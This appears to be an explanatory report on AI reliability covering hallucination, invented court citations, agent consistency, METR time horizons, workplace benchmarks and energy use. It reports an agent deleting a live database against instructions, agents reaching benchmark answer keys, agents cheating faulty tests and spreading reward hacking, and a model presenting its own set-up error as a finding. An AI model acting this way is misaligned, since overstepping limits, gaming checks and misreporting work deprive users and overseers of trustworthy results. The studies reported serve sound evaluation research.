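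Web search ought to help most with rare facts, because the model can read the answer and does not have to recall it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* mentions that some models get nearly 100% on SimpleQA. That probably depends on search, since the best of the four models in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues scored 71%. No comparable 2026 hallucination rate for web search appears to be public, and earlier results on harder material were much worse:

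- Legal research tools that look up documents before they answer hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time in a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites.
- AI assistants misrepresented the news in 45% of the cases that the European Broadcasting Union evaluated, according to Voronoi, a data-visualisation site. Misrepresentation is a broader category than invented facts.

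A model that uses search can retrieve the wrong document or misread the right one. Supplying the documents removes only the first problem. In GDP.pdf, a test built by the company Surge AI, models answer 100 professional questions from 4,592 pages of supplied text, tables and charts. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the best model in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, met every grading criterion on 33.2% of attempts. Leaving something out also counts as a failure, so the model did not necessarily hallucinate on the other two-thirds. Each task has about 13 criteria, so a model with an independent 92% chance of meeting each one would pass only about a third of the tasks.

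### Invented cases in court

The best-documented harm from hallucination is in court filings. In 2023 a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of later decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It had 116 entries in May 2025 (Willison, 2025), 1,545 in June 2026 (TinyApps, *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026) and more than 2,000 by November 2026 (Hicks, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026).

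Most of the cases involve people who represent themselves, but many involve lawyers. Vaquill, which sells legal software, used the database to count US decisions involving a lawyer for its *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), and found 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to early October. In England, a senior crown prosecutor cited a non-existent case to the High Court, apparently taken from an AI answer in a web search, according to a Guardian report quoted in guestposter's *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026).

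These counts show that invented citations often reach courts and that professional review does not always stop them. They cannot show how often models invent citations, or whether the rate is rising, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. If the number of such filings grew tenfold while the share with invented cases halved, the count would still rise fivefold. AI use is certainly widespread. In a 2026 survey cited by Hicks, 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Judges and opposing lawyers have probably also become better at spotting fakes, which would raise the count further. The database also leaves out fakes that nobody noticed. Vaquill quotes its statement that it "does not track the (necessarily wider) universe of all fake citations".

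### Right answers with faulty reasoning

A model can also reach a correct answer through false statements. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solve 79 hard physics questions in numbered steps. Physicists looked for the first false step in most of the 237 solutions, and two language models did the same for all of them. The lead author then settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed each label.

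The final answer was correct in 154 solutions, but 24 of those, or about 16%, contained a false step. Most of these errors did not affect the argument. Eight were in approaches that the model dropped or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation errors that left the answer unchanged. The other two solutions reached the right answer through an invalid argument. In one, the model had to count how many values in a set were below 14, and it wrongly argued that two of them were identical. Those two values are about 11.79 and 11.85, both below 14, so the count was still correct.

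Two cases are too few to estimate a rate. The figure of 24 is also uncertain, because the physicists and the language models agreed only 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. The study also left out multiple-choice questions, where lucky guesses are easier. Yeadon and colleagues found that 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely had an official answer that was wrong or made no physical sense, so a test that relied on those answers could have marked a correct solution as an error.

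## Does an agent do the same job reliably every time?

An agent takes many steps to finish a job, and a mistake in one step can spoil the ones after it. It can also do direct damage, since it may issue a refund or change a file before anyone notices an error. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University cite a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. They argue that an average success rate, the usual measure, gives users little idea of when an agent will fail or how badly.

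### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues score agents on consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. All the scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | What it covers | How the score works |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same outcome, by similar steps and at similar cost | Average of scores for outcomes, steps and cost; the outcome score for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed |
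| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Accuracy with the change divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 and averaged over the three kinds of change |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | 1 minus the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm could follow | 1 minus (share of tasks with a violation × average severity) |

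The outcome score measures how consistently an agent gets the same result on a task, so a task scores 1 whether the agent succeeds on all five runs or fails on all five. If the agent succeeds on four of the five, the task scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and if it succeeds on three, the task scores 0.04.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety is scored separately because averaging it in would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still get a high score.

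The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants that involves web browsing and files, and on 26 of the original 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, because the other 24 contained errors. Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The team then reworded each instruction in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats.

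The researchers also turned off random token selection where a model allowed it. Results still varied, which they attribute to the hardware and software that run the model. Rounding in parallel arithmetic can depend on how many other requests a server is handling, and a tiny difference early in a run can lead to a different choice later.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes two problems that the final version of the paper corrects. The original formula for outcomes gave zero to any task with mixed results, so four successes out of five scored the same as three. Some agents could also find the answers to GAIA, either in a folder that held the answer key or on websites that host copies of the test. The team blocked this access and added newer models.

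### Reliability has risen more slowly than accuracy

The least accurate of the 15 agents on the tracker completes 16.7% of its tasks, and the most accurate completes 80.0%. Their overall reliability scores vary much less, from 0.69 to 0.87. Newer models were slightly more reliable on τ-bench. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

This comparison probably makes progress look slower than it is, because accuracy and reliability are on different scales. Robustness makes up a third of the overall score, and 12 of the 15 agents already score above 0.9 on it, which leaves them little room to improve. In *New Paper*, a commentary on an earlier version of the results, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that a straight-line projection would take agents to 100% reliability in about three years. They doubt this will happen, because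 they expect the step from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%. They think agents that work alone where the stakes are high need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures stop mattering.

The four most accurate agents also have the highest scores for consistent outcomes, between 0.81 and 0.87. Even an average score of 0.85 means that between 16% and 23% of tasks sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, since each task was run five times and a task with mixed results loses between 0.64 and 0.96 of a point. The team did not give people the same tests, so the scores cannot show whether a human assistant would be more consistent.

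Rabanser and colleagues report that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that a larger model can solve a problem in more ways and so varies more from run to run. In the tracker's figures, this variation seems to affect methods more than results. The most accurate agent scores 0.85 for consistent outcomes but 0.63 for taking its steps in the same order, the second-lowest figure of the 15. A user who wants a working program may not care about the order, but an auditor reconstructing what the agent did probably will. Some weak models may also look consistent because they fail the same tasks every time; the least accurate agent scores 0.80 for consistent outcomes.

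### Tool faults and reworded instructions

Agents handle technical faults better than changes of wording. The median agent on the tracker scores 1.00 with faulty tools, which means no measurable loss of accuracy, and 0.87 with reworded instructions. One likely reason is that a fault usually produces an error message, so the agent can try again or use another tool, but nothing alerts the agent when it misreads an instruction.

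Rewording requests hurt agents more on GAIA than on τ-bench. An airline agent in τ-bench has only a few valid actions, so a slightly different reading of a request often leads to the same booking change. On the open web, where GAIA agents work, it can lead to a different search, and every later step then builds on the wrong pages.

Other tests suggest that agents are less robust to changes in their surroundings than these scores imply. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) found that agents which coped with reworded prompts broke down when the structure of the task changed. Its changes went further than those of Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton, which mostly affected names and formats, such as "flightNumber" for "flight_number". In one test, the agent had to fetch the bug report from a mock issue tracker instead of reading it in the instructions. In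 another, a script renamed variables and functions throughout the source code. Rabanser and colleagues say that their own changes cover only part of what agents meet in practice.

Agents have become better at estimating their overall success rate, but have improved much less at telling which tasks they got wrong. The tracker measures discrimination as the chance that an agent gives a randomly chosen success higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so a coin toss would score 0.5. The most accurate agent scores 0.80 for calibration but 0.54 for discrimination, so its confidence is almost useless for deciding which of its results to check. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it has stagnated and, in some recent models, worsened.

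### The same wrong repair five times

An agent that behaves consistently can still be wrong every time. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) had four models each try to repair 50 real bugs from five Python projects, five times per bug, and checked each repair with the project's own tests.

| Model | Runs that submitted a repair | Runs whose repair passed the tests | Bugs with five submitted repairs, all wrong |
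|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 |

GPT-5 submitted a repair in every run, so a dashboard that counted finished jobs would have shown no failures. On 19 of the 50 bugs, all five of its repairs were wrong, and these bugs account for 68% of its failed runs.

The five wrong repairs for a bug also tended to resemble each other. For GPT-5, they shared 36% of their code tokens on average, compared with 5% for repairs to unrelated bugs. This suggests that the agent misread the problem in the same way each time. In one case, a program silently converted one type of data to another, and the correct repair was to delete the few lines that did so. On all five runs, Claude instead kept the conversion and added a warning that the behaviour would change in future, taking 30 to 50 steps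 each time. GPT-5 made the same mistake in about seven steps.

This kind of repetition is expected if its cause lies in the model's weights and the wording of the bug report, since both stay the same between runs. Chance affects which commands the agent tries, but may not affect how it interprets the problem.

Different models can fail on the same bugs. Eight of the bugs were never solved by any model, and on seven bugs at least three of the four models each produced five wrong repairs. Some of these bugs may have misleading reports or incomplete tests, in which case the models are not entirely at fault. The study is also fairly small, used a very simple agent program, and tested models older than the leading ones of late 2026.

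Mehta tried two changes to the instructions. Asking the agent to explain the bug before editing any code changed GPT-5's success rate from 44.4% to 46.0% and Claude's from 65.2% to 64.8%. Asking GPT-5 to write a failing test first gave a success rate of 44.0%, although the number of bugs with five wrong repairs fell from 19 to 16. An agent that has misunderstood a bug can write a test based on the same misunderstanding.

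In another experiment, the bug was already fixed, so the right response was to change nothing. Every model still edited the correct code in at least 60% of runs. Like the guesses on factual questions in the previous section, these edits may partly result from training that rewards trying more than abstaining.

### Long conversations

Users often give an agent a job in pieces, adding details or changing the request as they go. According to *Geometry of Divergence* (2026), Laban and colleagues found in 2025 that performance fell by an average of 39% across six kinds of task when models received the instructions gradually instead of all at once. The models tended to answer too early and then rely on what they had written.

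Later work supports this explanation. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) repeated the experiment with mathematics problems and removed the model's earlier replies from the conversation, after which performance partly recovered. A wrong guess from the second message stays in the model's input and can influence the answer to the sixth.

Newer studies still find a decline:

- *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' conversations. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. Follow-up questions may simply be harder, so the conversation itself may not account for the whole drop.
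- *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) had six models write a program and then revise it over seven further requests. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the programs lost some behaviour that had been correct earlier, and later turns rarely restored it.
- *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that letting models look up documents improved their answers but did not remove the decline. The models with the best scores on single questions were not always the ones that held up best.

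A modest error rate per request could account for the losses in the programming study. If each of the seven revisions had the same independent chance of breaking something, a 7% chance would damage 40% of programs, and a 17% chance would damage 73%. Rerunning the old tests after each change would catch many of these errors. For ordinary questions, starting a new conversation with all the details in the first message often helps.

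These results come partly from models that are now old, so the size of the decline in the newest ones is uncertain.

### Agents that copy each other

Developers increasingly use teams of agents that share their work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, shows that one agent's misconduct can make others more likely to misbehave in the same way. A larger team may therefore be worse at catching errors than it would be if the agents' errors were independent.

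The experiments used programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. Agents could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code just to satisfy the test, which the instructions forbade. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. If the agents had acted independently, those last two figures would have been about the same.

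Most of the main results come from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every problem had a test that honest work could not pass. The percentages therefore show how strongly agents can influence each other, but not how often they cheat in ordinary use.

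### Repeated attempts and voting

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) found that taking the majority answer from three runs improved accuracy only slightly. It tested four models on 200 questions that required looking up several facts, with ten runs per question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 81.5% of single runs and on 82.2% by a majority of three. The other models gained between 0.1 and 2.0 percentage points. If Claude's errors had been independent across runs, a majority of three would have been right about 91% of the time.

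Voting failed because the runs often made the same error. For example, an early wrong search can lead to the same wrong answer each time. On 5.5% to 10% of the questions, depending on the model, the agent took similar steps on every run and the majority answer was wrong, so more votes would not correct it. Voting also requires answers that software can compare, which is easy for a name or a number but much harder for a report or a large program.

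Agreement works better as a filter. When the agent answered only if three runs agreed, accuracy rose to between 87% and 88% for three of the four models, which answered between 54% and 62% of the questions. Gemini 3 Pro gained only about one point. Agreement between runs also identified errors better than the agents' reported confidence, which was close to chance. The filter requires three runs per question and misses any error that all three share.

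An agent's average score can stay fairly stable between runs while many of its answers change. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a test of agents that use a scientific simulator, one agent's overall score varied by only about 5.5 percentage points between reruns, but its answers to 59% of the questions switched between right and wrong. A company that measures only the average could conclude that an agent is consistent when customers are getting different answers to the same question.

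### Automatic checks

A dependable check makes repeated attempts much more useful. In *Confident and Wrong*, using the project's tests to choose among three repairs would raise the success rate from 44% to 58% for GPT-5 and from 65% to 74% for Claude. The tests also show which bugs the agent got wrong on every attempt.

The check can be wrong, as in Vaid's experiments, where the faulty test rejected correct code and accepted cheats. A check can also be incomplete, so a repair can pass every test and still break something that no test covers. Many jobs have no good check. For example, a program can confirm that a refund matches the shop's records, but it can't confirm that an agent gave a grieving customer sensible advice. If an action is hard to undo, such as sending a payment, the check has to run before the agent acts.

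Another model can check the work. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat in the shared record, even though the reviewer had rejected it in nearly every case. In the large networks, warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings.

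### Human review

Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular despite their errors because a person usually reads the output before it takes effect. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of its tasks can still be a useful assistant, but the researchers would not let it work unattended.

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 jobs and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer who catches 90% of the errors leaves ten, which raises the success rate from 90% to 99%. To reach 99.9%, a second reviewer would have to catch nine of the ten errors the first one missed. But the second reviewer may tend to miss the same errors when a wrong repair looks plausible and both reviewers start from the same misleading bug report.

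The first reviewer also has to read all 1,000 jobs unless something indicates where the errors are. Running each job several times and reading only those where the answers disagree can reduce the work. Based on Claude's figures from Mehta's test, three runs would agree on about 124 of 200 questions, leaving 76 for a person. Nobody would check the 124 agreed answers, about 15 of which would be marked wrong. The true number of errors is probably somewhat lower, because the marking sometimes rejected a right answer over its wording, such as "and" in place of "&".

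## How long and how open-ended a job can an agent finish alone?

Human review takes time, so an agent's value depends partly on how much work it can finish before someone has to review it. The best-known measure of this is METR's time horizon. METR measures each task's length by how long a human expert takes to complete it, then estimates the length at which an agent has a 50% chance of success. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

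### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can, and times them. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which for two and eight hours would be √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. If it has no reliable timing for a task, it usually uses an expert's estimate. For example, people take about eight hours to write custom GPU code that speeds up a program for testing trading strategies, and about 30 hours to repair the control software of a four-wheeled robot (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*).

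Next, an agent attempts every task several times, usually six or eight, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR then fits a curve to the results. In a post on its statistical methods, METR gives a formula that is equivalent to this one:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *h* is the 50% horizon, since the formula gives one half when *t* equals *h*. The slope β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the *h* and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

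Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. A slope of about 0.6 fits both figures and implies that the agent has an 82% chance of finishing a one-hour task, 50% for a 12-hour task and 40% for a 24-hour task.

### What a horizon does not mean

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR. The people METR times know little about a project when they start, like a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the code might finish the same task much sooner, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can do any 12 hours of a professional's job.

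A task also counts as long only if it is one connected piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up. In a typical long task, such as debugging a complex system, each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

People fail some of these tasks too, but the human times come only from successful attempts. The horizon therefore compares an agent that fails half the time with people who succeeded, which biases the comparison slightly against the agent.

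### Horizons of about a working week

Lee lists METR's estimates for a series of leading models:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

By early 2026 METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. None took people more than about 30 hours, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an update using a new suite, with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. They put the horizons of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week. Faisal reports that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months, which amounts to tenfold growth in a year.

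This is faster than some specialists expected. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year and gave only a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that by March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too cautious. The comparison is approximate because the suite changed.

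### How precise are the figures?

The rate of growth is more certain than the horizon of any one model. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from about 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to about 8 or 20 hours. When an agent solves many of the hardest tasks, the data do not show where its success rate starts to decline.

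Longer tasks help with this problem, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one timing of a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for a month to do one. METR has therefore estimated human times more often for long tasks than for short ones. By its own analysis, about 80% of these estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks with the longest listed times are disproportionately ones whose length METR overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, although METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

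*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise time horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, as expected, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change the growth rate. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals, which could affect the growth rate.

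Scores can also depend heavily on how evaluators detect and treat cheating, as METR (2026) found when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Why long jobs are hard

Suppose a job has 100 steps, an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and any uncorrected error ruins the result. The chance that all 100 steps succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the agent catches and repairs nine errors in ten, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1% and the chance of success rises to about 90%.

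| Steps in the job | Success with 1% errors | Success with 0.1% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the agent do a job ten times as long with about the same chance of success. Small improvements in checking can therefore greatly increase the length of job an agent can finish, which may be one reason it has grown so fast.

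The calculation is too pessimistic when errors are harmless or the agent discovers them later, as often happens in programming. But it overestimates how much checking helps when the agent has misunderstood the job, as happened with the bug repairs in the previous section.

### From 50% to 99%

The same reasoning gives a rough way to convert a 50% horizon into horizons at higher success rates. Assume that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal error in each hour's worth of a task, measured in human time. If half of its attempts survive the first 40 hours' worth, half of those survive the next 40, so it completes 25% of 80-hour tasks. In general:

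chance of success = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Solving for *t* gives the longest task that an agent can complete with probability *p*:

*t* = *h* × log₂(1/*p*)

For a 50% horizon of 40 hours, about the length of a working week, this gives:

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes |

An agent that completes week-long tasks half the time might therefore succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about half an hour. People would also have short horizons at 99% reliability. METR's post on its methods mentions research suggesting that people fail even trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time.

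METR does not publish 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and the results would depend heavily on the choice of curve. For example, if Claude Opus 4.6 failed at a constant rate, its 12-hour horizon at 50% success would imply horizons of 3.9 hours at 80% and 10 minutes at 99%. A logistic curve with a slope of 0.6 gives 1.2 hours and 20 seconds instead.

### Some tasks always fail

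METR's repeated runs show that the constant-failure-rate model describes individual tasks poorly. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's page. For tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the constant-failure-rate model would predict a success rate between 63% and 40%. Over six runs, GPT-5 should then have had both successes and failures on at least 93% of those tasks. It did on only about a third, as the first section noted, and it always succeeded or always failed on the others.

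The risk of failure therefore depends more on which task the agent gets than on chance during the attempt. A company that wants to hand over a particular kind of job would learn more from trying the agent on several examples than from its average horizon. The 35-minute limit is too strict if the agent always succeeds on that kind of job, and even the 50% figure is no use if it always fails.

Differences between tasks also tend to make high-reliability horizons shorter than a constant failure rate implies, because the agent cannot do some of the short tasks. METR found that occasional failures on very easy tasks have a large effect on its curve. When it changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours, while the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. With a 50% horizon of nine hours, a constant failure rate would give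 an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours, so METR's curve nearly matches a constant failure rate once the failures on easy tasks are removed.

Length is an imperfect guide to difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a fixed relation between length and difficulty. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. If AI failed at a constant rate per minute of task length, it would fail the longer tasks up to 15 times as often. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Progress from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

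### Work that needs judgment

Most of METR's original tasks had clear instructions and a result that a program could mark, which much paid work lacks. Lee points out that goals can change during a project, people may have to decide which task needs doing, and they can disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well. METR's earlier research found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when graders judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

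The November update included some tasks that require judgment, and models did worse on them than on coding. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the designs clearly useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America. Both tasks are relevant to whether AI can take over AI research, since a researcher has to decide what is worth measuring and whether an argument is sound. Two kinds of task are too few to show how far models' judgment lags behind their coding in general, and graders can disagree about what counts as a useful design.

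An agent can answer a question correctly but lack the judgment to raise a related problem. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tests agents on tax work with incomplete instructions and conflicting records. One client, Anna, had moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asked whether to complete its sale in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly concluded that either date would meet the residence rule for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, which would have earned full marks on a test that graded only her question. But it did not mention that she would stop qualifying at about the end of August 2027, because the rule requires owners to have lived in the property for two of the five years before the sale. This deadline would matter a great deal if the sale fell through and she had to find another buyer.

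### Research tasks inside AI companies

OpenAI found that its agents completed, without human help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks its researchers gave them, Udinmwen reports. An agent with a 40-hour horizon would be expected to succeed on about 95% of three-hour tasks if its failure rate were constant, and on 83% if its success rate followed a logistic curve with a slope of 0.6. The comparison is rough, because the models and the ways of estimating task length differ, and a researcher may step in before an agent can recover. Still, the gap is too large for the shape of the curve to explain.

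Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark trends greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. He compared company data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models. The extrapolated horizon for 80% success was 26.7 hours in September 2026, which he calculates was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 and nine minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted.

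Naam is probably right that agents do much worse on messy work, but his ratios are a weak measure of how much worse. The 26.7-hour figure is extrapolated from another index, not measured by METR. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete as described. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon. Naam discusses this problem in a reply to critics, along with the possibility that Anthropic, whose data he mostly lacks, is well ahead of the other two companies. Researchers may also delegate harder work as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

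### Banking, law and consulting

Agents do better on office tasks with a more definite product. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include APEX-Agents, a set of tasks from investment banking, corporate law and management consulting that would take a professional several hours. Agents work with Google's office software, so they have to find and combine information across several applications. The leading scores in September 2026 were:

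| Model | Score | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 75.5% | ±4.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.5% | ±4.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | ±4.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 67.8% | ±5.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.8% | ±5.1 |

The top models' margins of error overlap, so their order is uncertain. Mercor built the tasks with its own network of experts and with companies in these industries, which should make them realistic. But someone had to turn each task into a self-contained assignment with an agreed way to mark it, and in an ordinary office that preparation is often part of the job.

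### Could AI do Epoch's work?

In November 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of performance on general tests.

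In an earlier round in October, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch marked the results against lists of requirements it would apply to a human employee's work. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over to AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

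Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if a person had submitted it, so the 65% figure does not mean that the models could do 65% of the work. The requirements that models met may also have been the easier ones. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Catching this kind of error takes a lot of work, because the report may look complete and a reviewer has to examine the set-up to see that the main result is false. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but produced a chart too crowded to read easily, while an Epoch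 designer made a simple one. The models did better at coding and data analysis, where the goal was clearer.

The standard is strict, since human employees' first drafts often need revision too. It also reflects one small organisation's needs, and a company with lower standards or better written instructions might accept more of the work. But Epoch's approach measures whether a colleague could use the result without repairing it, which a time horizon does not.

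Epoch dropped basic chart-making from the October test because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step in their daily work.

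## How much energy does a task take, and would a person use less?

Published figures for the electricity a task uses range from about a quarter of a watt-hour for a chatbot reply to several hundred watt-hours for a long agent run. The best figure at the low end comes from meters in data centres, while the figures for commercial agents are estimates based on token counts.

### Where the energy of a prompt goes

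Google has published the most detailed measurement. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), Elsworth, Huang and colleagues recorded the power drawn by the servers that run the Gemini apps and divided the energy by the number of prompts. In May 2025 the median text prompt used 0.24 Wh, enough to run a television for just under nine seconds.

| Part of the system | Energy per prompt | Share |
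|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 0.14 Wh | 58% |
| The servers' ordinary processors and memory | 0.06 Wh | 25% |
| Idle machines kept ready for busy periods and breakdowns | 0.02 Wh | 10% |
| Cooling, power conversion and other building overhead | 0.02 Wh | 8% |

The total includes the smaller models that sort and route prompts. It leaves out training, the internet connection and the user's own device.

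Google calculated the median in an unusual way. It ranked its models by average energy per prompt, found the model that handled the middle prompt, and reported that model's average. Suppose one model uses 0.24 Wh per prompt and handles 90% of the traffic, while another uses 12 Wh and handles the rest. The median would be 0.24 Wh, but the average across all prompts would be 1.4 Wh.

Estimating total energy use requires the average energy per request. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) reports a simulation of six kinds of request on large models. The median request used 0.30 Wh, but the average was 0.80 Wh because the most demanding 10% of requests used 58% of the energy. General chat averaged 0.26 Wh per request and deep problem solving averaged 5.5 Wh. The researchers chose the mix of tasks for illustration, so the size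 of the gap between median and average is uncertain.

They also estimate that a university would understate its AI electricity use by a factor of about 3.4 if it multiplied a typical figure for energy per prompt by the number of prompts people type, partly because some prompts trigger further calls to the model. A university with 20,000 students would still use only about 17 megawatt-hours a year, or less than one kilowatt-hour per student, with a plausible range of 3 to 47 megawatt-hours in total.

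### Tokens, context length and batching

The energy of a request depends on how much power the hardware draws and how long it works on the request. In simplified form, Garland and Heneghan's formula is:

energy in Wh = power in watts × (input tokens × seconds per input token + output tokens × seconds per output token) / 3,600

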